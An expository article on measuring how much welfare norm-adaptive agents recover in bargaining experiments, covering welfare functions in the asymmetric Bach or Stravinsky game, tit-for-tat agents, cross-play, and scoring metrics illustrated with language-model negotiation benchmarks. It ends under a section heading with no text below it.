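# Measuring the welfare recovered by norm adaptation in bargaining experiments

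## What norm adaptation is and what welfare it could recover

In a bargaining problem, two parties would both gain from an agreement but prefer different agreements. In a house sale, for example, buyer and seller may both be better off at any price within some range, but each extra dollar for the seller comes from the buyer. If they hold out for different prices, the sale can fall through. Trade deals, treaties and out-of-court settlements have the same structure.

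Such deals can fail because of greed, or because the parties act on different but defensible standards of fairness. Norm adaptation is a remedy for the second kind of failure, in which an agent changes its standard in response to what its partner does. In *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021) formally defined the idea and tested it on software agents. They had in mind two companies that separately train systems to negotiate for them, then deploy those systems without first agreeing on what counts as a fair result.

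### The asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky game

The simplest game with this problem is a variant of Bach or Stravinsky, often called the battle of the sexes. Two people want to go to a concert together, either Bach (B) or Stravinsky (S), and must choose at the same time without talking. The asymmetric version has these payoffs, with player 1's first in each cell.

| | Player 2 chooses B | Player 2 chooses S |
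|---|---|---|
| Player 1 chooses B | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Player 1 chooses S | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

Both matching outcomes are equilibria, meaning that neither player gains by switching alone. Both also lie on the Pareto frontier, the set of outcomes at which neither player can gain without the other losing. Player 1 prefers B and player 2 prefers S, so the game is a bargaining problem in the technical sense that it has several efficient equilibria over which the players have conflicting preferences. If the players fail to coordinate, they receive (0, 0), which is the disagreement point.

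Economists use welfare functions, which turn a pair of payoffs into a single score, to assess which outcome is fair. The utilitarian function adds the payoffs, the egalitarian function takes the smaller one, and the Nash function multiplies the players' gains over the disagreement point, which in this game equal their payoffs. The table below applies all three to the two matching outcomes and to a fair coin that both players can see, with heads meaning B and tails meaning S.

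| Outcome | Average payoffs | Utilitarian (sum) | Egalitarian (smaller) | Nash (product) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both choose B | 4, 1 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Both choose S | 2, 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Shared fair coin | 3, 1.5 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 4.5 |

The utilitarian norm selects B, the egalitarian norm selects S, and the fair coin maximises the Nash product. If a coin shows heads with probability p, the average payoffs are 2 + 2p and 2 − p, and their product, 4 + 2p − 2p², peaks at p = ½. When the game repeats, the players can get the same average payoffs without a coin by alternating between B and S.

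A fourth rule, the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, gives each player a gain in proportion to the most that player could gain. Those maximums are 4 and 2 here, so player 1 should receive twice as much as player 2, and the rule selects (3, 1.5). The Nash rule selects the same outcome, but this is a coincidence of these payoffs, and the two rules can select different outcomes in other games.

The scores also depend on the units the experimenter uses for the payoffs. Suppose all of player 2's payoffs are multiplied by four, so that the matching outcomes become (4, 4) and (2, 8). The players' choices are the same as before, but the utilitarian norm now picks S, with a sum of 10 against 8, and the egalitarian norm picks B, with a minimum of 4 against 2. The Nash norm still picks the fair coin. Utilitarian and egalitarian scores make sense only if one player's points are comparable with the other's.

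Welfare functions do rule out some outcomes. Stastny and colleagues ask for two properties that they regard as uncontroversial. The best outcome under the function should be Pareto-optimal, and the score should not change when the players swap places (impartiality). In their example, a game has two equilibria, with payoffs of (15, 10) and (1, 11). Player 2 slightly prefers the second, but it is not the best outcome under any impartial welfare function. Impartiality also settles the ordinary, symmetric version of Bach or Stravinsky, with payoffs of (3, 2) and (2, 3), because a fair coin flip between the two is acceptable under every impartial function. Reasonable standards lead to different outcomes only in asymmetric games, which is why the 2021 experiments concentrate on them.

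Two agents in the asymmetric game can both get nothing if each has its own standard and is unwilling to change it. This happens when player 1 is utilitarian and chooses B, while player 2 is egalitarian and chooses S. Such a case, where two agents follow norms that prescribe different outcomes, is called normative disagreement.

Selfishness has little to do with this failure to coordinate, which also happens when the norms are swapped. An egalitarian player 1 then chooses S and a utilitarian player 2 chooses B. Each chooses its partner's preferred concert rather than its own, and the result is still (0, 0). *Multi-agent learning in mixed-motive coordination problems*, an earlier working draft by Stastny, Treutlein and colleagues, reports that trained agents with mismatched norms averaged zero whichever player had which norm.

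### Norms, fixed and adaptive

A welfare function specifies which outcome to aim for, but an agent in a repeated game also needs to know what to do when its partner does something else. Stastny and colleagues therefore define a norm by the policies that comply with it, a test for whether the partner has deviated, and the punishment policies to use when the test is positive. A policy is a complete rule from what an agent has observed to what it does next. In the repeated concert game, one norm is "always choose B, and if your partner deviates, keep choosing B". Another replaces B with S. In these experiments, the choice of welfare function determines the norm.

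A fixed-norm agent follows one norm whatever its partner does. It can still react, by punishing for example, but every reaction is part of that norm. A norm-adaptive agent can follow different norms depending on what it has observed. Formally, the agent's norm set, the collection of norms it is able to follow, must contain at least two members, and for every norm in the set there must be some history of play after which the agent follows it. An agent would not qualify if its second norm were stored in memory but no partner could bring it out.

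The definition of a norm also covers the rules adaptive agents use to settle a disagreement, such as who should give way first. Two agents might have different rules of this kind, which Stastny and colleagues call higher-order norms. Their theory allows for higher-order norms, but they do not test them.

### Testing agents with strangers

Agents that train together arrive at a shared standard, so normative disagreement stays hidden if they only play each other. Experimenters therefore distinguish self-play, in which agents play the partners they trained with, from cross-play, in which they play partners that trained separately.

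The difference can be large even when nobody's interests conflict. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a game of ten levers. Two players each pull one, and they score only if they pull the same one. Nine levers pay 1 point and the tenth pays 0.9. Agents that trained together agreed on one of the 1-point levers and scored the full point. They failed to coordinate when paired with agents from other training runs, because nothing distinguishes one 1-point lever from another and each run had picked its own. Two strangers who both choose at random among the nine score 1/9 of a point on average, or about 0.11. The sensible choice with a stranger is the 0.9 lever, because it is the only one that stands out.

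Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, set out the usual arithmetic. Let J(a, b) be the average score when an agent from training run a takes the first seat and an agent from run b takes the second. The cross-play score of the two runs is then

½ [J(a, b) + J(b, a)],

which evens out any advantage of sitting in one seat or the other. With many runs, the experimenter fills in a square table of every run against every other. The average along the diagonal is the self-play score, the average off the diagonal is the cross-play score, and the gap between them measures how far the agents depend on conventions peculiar to their own training.

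Wolski and colleagues study games in which both players receive the same reward, so J is one number. In a bargaining problem, each cell of the table holds two payoffs, and combining them into a score requires choosing a welfare function, which is what the agents disagree about. Cross-play also mixes pairs of strangers who happen to follow the same norm with pairs who don't. The two kinds of pairing need to be reported separately, as Stastny and colleagues do, because a loss between agents with the same welfare function comes from some other accident of training. Norm adaptation can only be expected to recover the loss that mismatched norms cause.

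### Tit-for-tat with one welfare function

The fixed-norm agents in the 2021 experiments use a version of approximate Markov tit-for-tat (amTFT). Ordinary tit-for-tat is a strategy for the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, but both do worse if both betray than if both cooperate. It cooperates first and then copies the partner's last move. This works when the moves are labeled "cooperate" and "defect". In a richer game, where players walk around a grid picking things up, individual moves have no such labels, so the agent has to work out what counts as cooperation.

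In training, the agent uses reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by numerical rewards) to learn a cooperative policy for both seats that maximises a chosen welfare function w. The original algorithm always used the utilitarian sum, but Stastny and colleagues allow any w and write the result as amTFT(w). The agent also learns a punishment policy, which in their version minimises the partner's reward.

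The agent begins play with the cooperative policy and monitors its partner. At each step it compares the reward from the partner's actual move with the reward the cooperative move would have brought. If the partner has profited by departing from the cooperative policy, the agent counts this as defection and switches to punishment. It simulates play up to 20 steps ahead to decide how long to punish, then returns to cooperation afterwards. The original method could also use simulated future play to calculate the partner's profit. Stastny and colleagues dropped that step because noise in the simulations made the agent detect defections that had not happened.

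In the concert game under this procedure, player 1 is utilitarian and chooses B, while player 2 is egalitarian and chooses S. Player 1's cooperative policy has player 2 choosing B as well, which would give player 2 a payoff of 1 instead of the 0 it gets. Because player 2 lost a point by departing from player 1's norm, player 1 detects no defection, does not punish, and chooses B again. Player 2 applies the same test to player 1, so the pair can continue like this for the whole episode, which lasted 20 rounds in these experiments. An amTFT(w) agent can only cooperate by its own norm or punish, and neither helps here.

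In other games the same agent makes the opposite mistake and punishes a partner that was trying to be fair. This can happen when the partner follows a different norm and profits by taking something that the agent's norm does not allow.

### Tit-for-tat with a norm set

The adaptive version, amTFT(W), takes a set of welfare functions W in place of the single function w. In outline, it works like this:

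1. The agent picks one welfare function from its set, either at random or in order of preference, and plays the corresponding cooperative policy.
2. It checks whether its partner is merely playing by a different welfare function. If so, it draws again from its set and plays by whichever function comes up.
3. If the partner's behaviour is real defection, the agent punishes, just as amTFT(w) would.

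Because the check for normative disagreement comes before the final step, an honest difference over fairness does not lead to punishment.

Suppose player 1 has both the utilitarian and the egalitarian norm in its set and player 2 has only the egalitarian one. If player 1 starts with the utilitarian norm, it chooses B while player 2 chooses S, and neither earns anything in the first round. Player 1 notices the mismatch and redraws from its set until it draws the egalitarian norm. Both players then choose S and earn 2 points each per round. If both players are adaptive, they may redraw at the same time, swap norms and mismatch again. If their sets have no norm in common, their norms can never match. Adapting may also put a player at risk, since the flexible player in this example ended up following the inflexible player's norm.

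The amTFT(W) agent searches for a match without estimating its partner's norm. It keeps no record of how likely each candidate is, and with uniform redrawing it is as likely to try an improbable norm as a probable one. *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (2024) describes agents that do estimate norms. Each starts with a probability for every set of norms that the whole group might be obeying, where a norm is a yes-or-no rule that classifies an agent's past behaviour as compliant or not. An experimenter could check these agents' explicit beliefs about which rules are in force against the truth, but amTFT(W) has no comparable beliefs to check. Stastny and colleagues suggest drawing more often the welfare functions that the partner is more likely to hold, which would be a step towards estimation.

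The second step also has a gap, because the 2021 paper calls the switching procedure hard-coded but does not state how an agent distinguishes a partner with a different welfare function from one that is cheating. This matters little in the concert game, where nobody can profit from a mismatch. In games with a real temptation to cheat, making that distinction is a good part of the difficulty.

Agents that can talk could skip the search by using a protocol from the working draft by Stastny and colleagues, in which both agents announce their norm sets before play. If the sets overlap, the protocol draws one norm at random from the overlap and both agents follow it. Otherwise, each agent falls back on a default policy. If both agents announce the utilitarian and inequity-averse norms, they play B half the time and S half the time, so their average payoffs are (3, 1.5), the same as with the shared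 coin.

### The environments of the 2021 experiments

Stastny and colleagues used four games. Two contain normative disagreement, and the other two serve as a comparison because each has a single cooperative outcome that any reasonable norm would pick.

| Environment | What the players do | Room for normative disagreement | Temptation to defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterated prisoner's dilemma | Repeatedly cooperate or defect | No | Yes |
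| Coin Game | Move around a grid collecting red and blue coins | No | Yes |
| Iterated asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky | Repeatedly choose B or S | Yes | No |
| Asymmetric bargaining Coin Game | Move around a grid with one shared coin and one private coin | Yes | Yes |

In the Coin Game, a player earns 1 point for any coin it picks up and loses 2 whenever the other player picks up a coin of the first player's colour. Cooperation therefore means not taking coins of the other player's colour, and the players have no other version of cooperation to disagree over.

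In the asymmetric bargaining version, the richest of the four, two coins appear on the grid at a time. The Cooperation coin pays out only if both players step onto it together, and it pays one of them more than the other. Only the player whose colour matches the Disagreement coin can take it. The total payoff is highest when the players always take the Cooperation coin, which makes this the utilitarian outcome. An inequality-averse norm lets the player who earns less from the Cooperation coin sometimes take a Disagreement coin instead. A utilitarian tit-for-tat agent treats this as defection, and Stastny and colleagues observed amTFT(w) agents punishing such moves.

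The second norm in the experiments is not quite the egalitarian rule from the concert example. In place of the smaller payoff the agents maximise an inequity-averse function, which takes the sum of the payoffs and subtracts a penalty for inequality:

w = V₁ + V₂ − β · E|e₁ − e₂|

Here V₁ and V₂ are the players' expected total rewards, with later rewards counting for less, and e₁ and e₂ are running tallies of the rewards each has received, in which older rewards gradually fade. E denotes the expected value, and β sets how heavily inequality counts. The working draft says this function was chosen for convenience, because standard reinforcement learning can maximise it directly, while other welfare functions may be less suited to that method. For a sufficiently large β, the function selects the same outcome as the egalitarian rule in the concert game. In a single round with no fading, for example,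 B scores 5 − 3β and S scores 4, so the function selects S when β exceeds one third.

Norms can clash even when nobody specifies a welfare function. Stastny and colleagues also trained agents with Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA), a method in which each learner accounts for how its own changes will affect what its partner learns next. LOLA contains no explicit standard of fairness, yet in the working draft, agents from separate runs on the concert game settled on different habits. Some always chose B (the utilitarian outcome), some always chose S (the egalitarian outcome) and some alternated (the Nash outcome). Agents from different runs often failed to coordinate with each other.

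In all four games, the experimenters assume that every player knows exactly what its partner is paid for each outcome. Real negotiators seldom know this and have reasons to misstate their own payoffs, as Stastny and colleagues acknowledge. The assumption is still useful for a first measurement because it rules out misjudging what the other player wants as the reason two amTFT(w) agents with different welfare functions end at (0, 0) in the concert game.

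In that game, the mismatch reduces the total payoff from 5 or 4 points a round to 0. An adaptive agent may recover some of this loss, but it cannot recover the points lost before it finds a match, and the norm it settles on may not be the one that scores highest on the experimenter's own welfare function. Stastny and colleagues found that adaptation significantly improved cross-play in both games with normative disagreement. The quantity to measure is the part of the loss from mismatched norms that adaptation recovers.

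## Scoring outcomes by agreement rate, surplus and distance from the Pareto frontier

To measure how much of the loss adaptation recovers, an experimenter must first choose how to score an episode. Bargaining studies mostly use three scores. The agreement rate is the share of episodes that end in a deal or a coordinated outcome. Surplus is what a player gains over the disagreement point, usually expressed as a share of the maximum possible gain, and joint surplus is the sum of the two players' gains. Distance from the Pareto frontier measures how far the outcome falls short of efficiency.

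The agreement rate is the most direct measure of the failure that norm adaptation addresses. Mismatched fixed-norm agents in the asymmetric concert game have an agreement rate of zero. But the rate is 100% for any pair that coordinates, whether on B, with payoffs of (4, 1), or on S, with payoffs of (2, 2). The rate is also easy to inflate, since an agent that accepts any offer will nearly always reach a deal.

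### How agreement and surplus fit together

Call an episode feasible if at least one deal would leave both players better off than no deal. Suppose there are N feasible episodes and K of them end in agreement. Let s be the surplus in an episode as a share of the maximum, with s = 0 when the players fail to agree. The failures add nothing to the total, so

(total of s over N episodes) / N = (K / N) × (total of s over K agreements) / K.

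Average surplus over all feasible episodes equals the agreement rate times average surplus when the players agree. This holds because failures score zero, which is why surplus has to be measured from the disagreement point. It does not hold for raw payoffs if the players keep something when talks break down.

For example, agents that agree 95% of the time on deals worth 75% of the maximum obtain 71% of the maximum overall. Agents that agree only 80% of the time, but on deals worth 95% of the maximum, obtain more (76%) even though they fail to agree four times as often.

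Real agents show the same reversal. *TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had 13 language models haggle over a price with a simulated counterpart whose price limit, urgency and bargaining manner were hidden. For comparison, it also ran simple scripts that move a fixed share of the remaining distance to their own limit with each offer.

| Agent | Agreement rate | Surplus given agreement | Surplus over all feasible episodes |
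|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.3% | 0.699 | 0.694 |
| GLM-5.1 | 95.1% | 0.721 | 0.686 |
| Gemma-4-31B-IT | 99.8% | 0.641 | 0.640 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 99.9% | 0.523 | 0.522 |
| Script conceding 30% per offer | 99.9% | 0.387 | 0.387 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 52.2% | 0.363 | 0.189 |

Twelve of the thirteen models agreed in over 95% of feasible episodes, so the agreement rate now barely distinguishes them. GLM-5.1 closed fewer deals than Gemma but earned more. The script matched the best agreement rate in the table but earned little more than half of Claude's surplus.

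The surplus in this table is the tested agent's own share. When two parties bargain over a price, any surplus one doesn't get goes to the other, so GLM-5.1's lead over Gemma shows that it bargained harder but doesn't measure total welfare. A study of norm adaptation can use the same identity, replacing the agent's surplus with joint surplus.

Surplus given agreement can mislead when read alone, because adaptation changes which episodes end in a deal. Suppose fixed-norm agents agree in 50 of 100 episodes, on deals worth 95% of the maximum. Adaptive agents reach the same 50 deals and 40 more, worth 70% each. Surplus over all 100 episodes rises from 47.5% to 75.5%, while surplus given agreement falls from 95% to 84%. No episode has a worse outcome, and the average falls only because it now includes lower-value deals from difficult episodes where the fixed-norm agents failed to agree.

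### When the players bargain only over price

In some games, joint surplus gives no information beyond the agreement rate. Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (*Used Car Salesbots?*, 2026) tested language models as buyers and sellers of cheap groceries such as rice, soap and canned tuna. In each of up to six rounds, both sides send a message and name a price at the same time. If the buyer's bid is at least as high as the seller's ask, they trade at the midpoint. The experimenters always set the buyer's maximum price above the seller's minimum, so a deal that benefited both sides was always possible.

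The price only determines how the buyer and seller divide the joint surplus. Any trade yields the full surplus and a failed negotiation yields none, so average joint surplus measures the same thing as the agreement rate. The five off-the-shelf models closed between 97.5% and 100% of their deals, so their joint surplus was close to the maximum even in conditions where one side took about 70% of the gains.

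Miceli-Barone and colleagues then trained a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, by reinforcement learning, with its own profit as the reward and zero for no deal. In one version, a single model learned to play both roles against itself. They compared the trained and untrained models on identical scenarios, including some in which the buyer knew both price limits and the seller knew only its own. In those scenarios, one of the two training methods raised the price in completed deals by 0.21 of the available surplus. When failed negotiations are included, the seller gained only 0.15 and the buyer lost 0.22. Total welfare fell from 0.900 to 0.831 of the maximum because the trained agents closed fewer deals.

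The largest loss, 0.14, came when this model played the seller against an untrained buyer. When it played only the buyer, total welfare stayed about the same or rose slightly in the matching condition. An experimenter who looked only at prices would have judged the seller successful and missed the trades that no longer took place.

### Deals that leave someone worse off

An agreement rate also counts a deal as a success when a player should have refused it. When Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained a model only as a seller, one of the two training methods pushed the average price slightly above the most the buyer was willing to pay. A buyer paying that price would have done better to walk away, but the joint surplus is unchanged because the seller's extra gain cancels the buyer's loss. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026) tested language models on negotiating contracts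 and found that 15.1% of the agreed deals failed to benefit both parties.

In a third of the episodes that Zhang and colleagues generated, the seller's minimum was higher than the buyer's maximum, so no deal was acceptable to both and any agreement was a mistake. They report the agreement rate for these episodes separately, and it was zero for twelve of the thirteen models. A rate pooled across all episodes would be hard to interpret, because an agent with perfect judgement would score 67% and an agent that agreed to everything would score 100%.

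The concert game avoids both problems because either concert is better for both players than a mismatch. The problems return in negotiations with private price limits, where an agent that adapts too readily may end up with a loss.

### Four measures of distance from the frontier

Experimenters measure distance from the Pareto frontier in at least four ways:

- the share of outcomes exactly on the frontier
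- the share within some tolerance of it
- the Euclidean distance, meaning the straight-line distance from the players' pair of payoffs to the nearest efficient pair
- the shortfall from the largest joint surplus that any outcome offers

As an illustration, the table below applies three of these measures to average payoffs over 20 rounds of the concert game. It treats every mixture of the two matching outcomes as available to the players.

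| What the pair does | Average payoffs | On the frontier | Euclidean distance | Share of largest sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always B | 4, 1 | Yes | 0 | 100% |
| Alternates B and S | 3, 1.5 | Yes | 0 | 90% |
| Always S | 2, 2 | Yes | 0 | 80% |
| Mismatches once, then always S | 1.9, 1.9 | No | 0.14 | 76% |
| B in half the rounds, mismatches in the rest | 2, 0.5 | No | 1.34 | 50% |
| Always mismatches | 0, 0 | No | 2.83 | 0% |

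The pair that mismatches once behaves much like a successful adaptive agent with a fixed-norm partner. Counting only episodes exactly on the frontier groups this pair with the one that never coordinates. Counting episodes within some tolerance of the frontier solves this, but the experimenter has to choose the tolerance, and outcomes just inside and just outside it are classified differently. Euclidean distance from the frontier needs no cut-off, but it changes if the experimenter rescales one player's payoffs.

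The pair that always chooses S is on the frontier but reaches only 80% of the largest sum. If outcomes are scored by their shortfall from that sum, two egalitarian agents that follow their shared norm perfectly lose a fifth of the available score, while two utilitarian agents lose nothing. This measure therefore favours one of the two norms whose disagreement is being studied. Distance from the frontier favours neither norm, but it cannot be used to rank efficient outcomes.

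### Which outcomes count as available

The result for the alternating pair depends on what the players are allowed to do. In a single round with no shared signal, they cannot reach average payoffs of (3, 1.5). If each player tosses a separate fair coin, they match only half the time and average (1.5, 0.75). A shared coin gives them an average of (3, 1.5), which lies on the straight line between (2, 2) and (4, 1). That line is the frontier only when the players can randomise jointly or take turns.

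An experimenter who leaves mixtures of outcomes out of the frontier can score cooperation as inefficient. Suppose the list of efficient outcomes contains only (4, 1) and (2, 2). A pair that alternates equally between them averages (3, 1.5), which appears to be 1.12 points from the nearest efficient outcome, although the correct distance is zero. This error would mainly penalize agents that follow the Nash norm, which recommends this mixture.

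The frontier also changes if players can transfer points to each other. Suppose player 1 can transfer points to player 2 one for one. The pair could then choose B and have player 1 give player 2 1.5 points, leaving both with 2.5. Both get more than they would at (2, 2), so always choosing S is no longer efficient. Every efficient outcome now has payoffs that sum to 5.

In ordinary trade, the price divides the surplus between buyer and seller. The buyer gains the value of the contract minus the price, and the seller gains the price minus the cost. The price cancels when these gains are added, so the other terms of the contract determine the total surplus. If a contract yields less than the largest possible surplus, the parties can improve those terms and use the price to share the extra gain. The Pareto frontier is therefore a straight line along which total surplus is at its maximum, and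 an outcome's Euclidean distance from it is the surplus shortfall divided by √2.

### AgenticPay: many agreements, few of them efficient

Liu, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *From Chats to Markets*, used this property to build AgenticPay, a benchmark of 160 negotiation tasks covering online shopping, food delivery, taxi rides and apartment rentals. Buyer and seller have private values for the price and for terms such as delivery time or length of lease, and each message contains a complete proposed contract. They reach a deal when both propose the same contract, and the deal is valid only if neither side would do better without it. In each test, one model plays all the buyers and sellers.

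The five models nearly always finished their negotiations, with between 0.6% and 8.2% of tasks running out of time, but the contracts they agreed on achieved an average joint surplus of only 57% to 67% of the maximum. Claude Sonnet 4.6 came within 0.05 of the Pareto frontier more often than any other model, in 21.2% of its agreements, compared with 14.5% for GPT-5.4.

Liu and colleagues also counted the deals that were both efficient and fair. They counted a deal as fair if the two sides' shares of the maximum surplus, multiplied together, came to at least 0.20. This test is lenient, since a deal on the frontier passes with a split as uneven as 72 to 28. Even so, no more than 8.9% of any model's agreements passed both tests. The figure was 8.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 8.1% for GPT-5.4, so Claude's lead in efficiency came almost entirely from lopsided deals.

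Some of the shortfall comes from how agents are paired rather than how they bargain. In 120 of the 160 tasks, there are several buyers or several sellers, and the maximum is the best contract that any buyer and seller in the market could have signed. Two agents can therefore bargain perfectly and still miss the maximum because a different pair could have signed a better contract. The 40 tasks with one buyer and one seller are a cleaner test for a study of norms, but the published frontier rates cover all 160.

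The benchmark's main score combines completion, speed and welfare. A valid deal in the first round earns 20 points out of 100 even if one side gains nothing from it, up to 80 more depend on the product of the two sides' shares, and the total shrinks with each round. GPT-5.4 scores 35.6 on this scale and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scores 34.8, but Claude leads on joint surplus over all tasks, by 0.43 to 0.41. The differences are small, but the order changes because the main score rewards speed and completion as well as welfare. Readers can't separate these components from the combined score alone.

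### Equal splits and joint optimums

An equal split is an obvious compromise for agents that disagree about fairness, but it may be wasteful. *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (Yao, Zou and Hawkins, 2026) studies this in a game where two agents buy resources from a common pool. Each agent has private projects that need particular combinations of resources, such as three units of wood and two of stone. The agents exchange up to five messages each, then submit their purchases at the same time. If their combined request for any resource exceeds the pool, both earn nothing that round.

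Yao and colleagues ran 720 four-round games with three models. In 12.5% of rounds, both agents asked for the same quantity of a shared resource, and 48.8% of these equal splits produced a joint reward below the maximum. The researchers interpret the equal splits as a shortcut that saves the agents from finding out what each needs.

The figure is weaker evidence than it looks. As an illustration, a simple average of the reported success rates across all six pairings and three levels of conflict puts about 48% of all rounds below the maximum, so equal splits failed about as often as other outcomes. The study also measured success against the largest joint reward rather than the Pareto frontier, so an equal outcome like (2, 2) in the concert game would count as a failure.

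A follow-up experiment gives better support for the idea of a shortcut. When the experimenters showed both agents each other's projects in advance, wasteful equal splits fell from 5.0% to 1.7% of rounds. The share of rounds at the joint maximum did not rise, going from 52.9% to 50.0%, so avoiding equal splits was evidently not enough for the agents to find the best plan.

The same study shows that counting perfect outcomes can rank pairs differently from measuring surplus. Where the agents' goals conflicted most, two copies of GPT-5 Mini reached the joint maximum in 38.4% of rounds. GPT-5 Mini paired with Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 34.4%, yet it earned 79.8% of the maximum reward, compared with 68.2% for the matching pair. The difference follows from the surplus identity, because the matching pair asked for too much and earned nothing in 22.7% of rounds, compared with 10.6% for the mixed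 pair. As an illustration, dividing each pair's earnings by its share of valid rounds gives about 88% for the matching pair and 89% for the mixed pair, so the mixed pair earned more overall mainly because it had fewer invalid rounds.

### Similar surplus by different routes

Agents can also earn the same surplus by behaving differently, and the differences would matter a great deal with a new partner. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 216 people with language models and with Bayesian agents, programs that estimate the other players' preferences from the trades those players accept and refuse. Groups of three traded coloured chips that each player valued differently. Each player made three proposals per game, and the experimenters calculated the largest total gain possible without leaving anyone worse off than at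 the start.

In the version with three colours, people obtained 59% of that maximum and GPT-4o, a model from 2024, obtained 62%, a difference well within chance. The Bayesian agents obtained 80%. People mostly offered about as many chips as they asked for. In its typical accepted trade, GPT-4o offered 1.6 chips for each one it requested, and other copies of GPT-4o readily accepted its offers. The Bayesian agents asked for more than they gave, and their offers were often refused.

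The Bayesian agents still earned the most despite those refusals, because a rejected proposal uses up one turn but doesn't end the game. The share of proposals that partners accept therefore differs from the agreement rate in the identity, where a failure ends the episode with nothing, and confusing the two would make the best performers look like the worst.

Each group in this experiment contained only one kind of player. GPT-4o's generosity worked among other generous players, but the 62% doesn't show how it would fare against a Bayesian agent that keeps asking for more. An adaptive agent has the same problem if it reaches agreement simply by giving in. Qian and colleagues recommend reporting the agreement rate and surplus together with measures of how the agents bargained, such as the terms they offered and the opportunities they missed.

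### What to report and how to count failures

A useful report on norm adaptation gives the agreement rate, joint surplus given agreement, and joint surplus over all feasible episodes, so that readers can check the figures against the identity. It also gives each player's average payoff and the distance from the frontier. That distance is easier to interpret alongside a baseline, such as the score of a random acceptable deal. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of supply-chain bargaining, comes close to this by reporting the agreement rate, the number of rounds, and surplus with and without a discount for delay.

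The average should include failed negotiations, scored at the disagreement payoffs. Including them affects the conclusion in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026). Agents negotiated ten terms of a car sale, and in some conditions each received a ranked list of the other's priorities. Among completed deals, the lists reduced the average distance from the Pareto frontier from 0.084 to 0.053 and raised the two sides' combined utility from 1.10 to 1.17. But the share of negotiations that ended without a deal rose from 5% to 13%. In an illustrative calculation that scores those failures as zero, average combined utility is slightly lower with the lists (1.01) than without them (1.05).

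Even that reversal is uncertain. Cosentino and colleagues ran the same two conditions again in another part of their study, with 100 negotiations each, and 14% failed with the lists and 13% without. The same calculation now favours the lists, by 0.99 to 0.95. At this sample size, a few more or fewer failures can change which condition scores higher, so the agreement rate needs a margin of error as much as the surplus does.

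In a repeated game, the experimenter must also specify whether the agreement rate counts rounds or episodes. A pair that mismatches once and then coordinates for 19 rounds has an agreement rate of 95% if every round counts and 100% if only the episode's ending counts. The second measure omits what an adaptive agent lost while searching for a compatible norm, but joint surplus summed over all rounds includes that loss.

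Scoring also needs a rule for deals that leave a player worse off than no deal. Liu and colleagues score them as zero, while Miceli-Barone and colleagues count their full joint surplus. The choice has a large effect. In Liu and colleagues' results, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's average joint surplus is 0.67 among agreed contracts but 0.54 over all tasks, although it ran out of time in only 0.6% of them. Most of the drop presumably comes from contracts that one side should have refused. Readers can apply either rule if a report gives each player's actual payoff, including any loss, and the number of deals that fell below the disagreement point.

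Some failures are technical, such as an unreadable reply or an absurd price. Miceli-Barone and colleagues dropped the few trials in which the price exceeded five times the buyer's limit. Dropping such trials is reasonable when they are rare and occur equally often in every condition. But an adaptive agent may have longer instructions and more steps to get wrong. If it fails more often as a result, excluding those failures would exaggerate the welfare it recovers. Studies should therefore report the number of exclusions separately for adaptive and fixed-norm agents, and give results with and without the excluded trials.

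## Comparing welfare when agents disagree about fairness

Scoring outcomes with a single welfare function favors the agent whose view of fairness it matches. If the score is the sum of payoffs, two egalitarian agents in the asymmetric concert game get only four fifths of the maximum score, even when they coordinate perfectly. Scoring by the smaller payoff has the opposite bias and gives two utilitarian agents half the maximum score.

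*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) points out that Pareto optimality and welfare maximisation coincide when all players receive the same reward, so in that case the experimenter doesn't need to choose between welfare functions. In a bargaining problem, the experimenter has to pick one or find a score that gives credit to more than one.

### NormalizedScore

Stastny and colleagues judge each pair by whichever function gives it the best mark. They take a set W of the welfare functions used in the game in question, and choose a disagreement outcome, written π_d, to represent failed cooperation. A pair of policies π then receives

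NormalizedScore(π) = max over w in W of [w(π) − w(π_d)] / [max over π′ of w(π′) − w(π_d)].

Each welfare function w in the set gives a fraction, which is the pair's welfare gain over the disagreement outcome divided by the largest gain any pair of policies could have made. The score is the highest of these fractions. It is 0 at the disagreement outcome and 1 for any outcome that is best under at least one function in the set. The common scale also makes different games comparable.

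The table below applies the formula to the concert game. The disagreement point is (0, 0), and the players can jointly randomize between the two concerts.

| | Both choose B | Both choose S | Shared fair coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average payoffs | 4, 1 | 2, 2 | 3, 1.5 |
| Utilitarian fraction | 5/5 = 1 | 4/5 = 0.8 | 4.5/5 = 0.9 |
| Egalitarian fraction | 1/2 = 0.5 | 2/2 = 1 | 1.5/2 = 0.75 |
| Nash fraction | 4/4.5 = 0.89 | 4/4.5 = 0.89 | 4.5/4.5 = 1 |
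| Highest, utilitarian and egalitarian only | 1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Highest, all three functions | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Lowest, utilitarian and egalitarian only | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.75 |

The 2021 experiments used the inequity-averse function instead of the egalitarian one. In a single round with β = 1, the two functions give the same fractions. Raising the penalty β lowers the fraction for B, and when β exceeds 5/3, B scores lower than a mismatch, even though both players prefer B.

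The main argument for taking the highest fraction is that it treats the two norms alike. Suppose two pairs each mismatch in the first of 20 rounds, after which one pair always chooses B and the other always chooses S. Both score 0.95, the share of rounds in which they coordinated. If the score were based on the sum of payoffs, the pair that chose B would score 0.95 and the pair that chose S would score 0.76.

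### Which functions belong in the set

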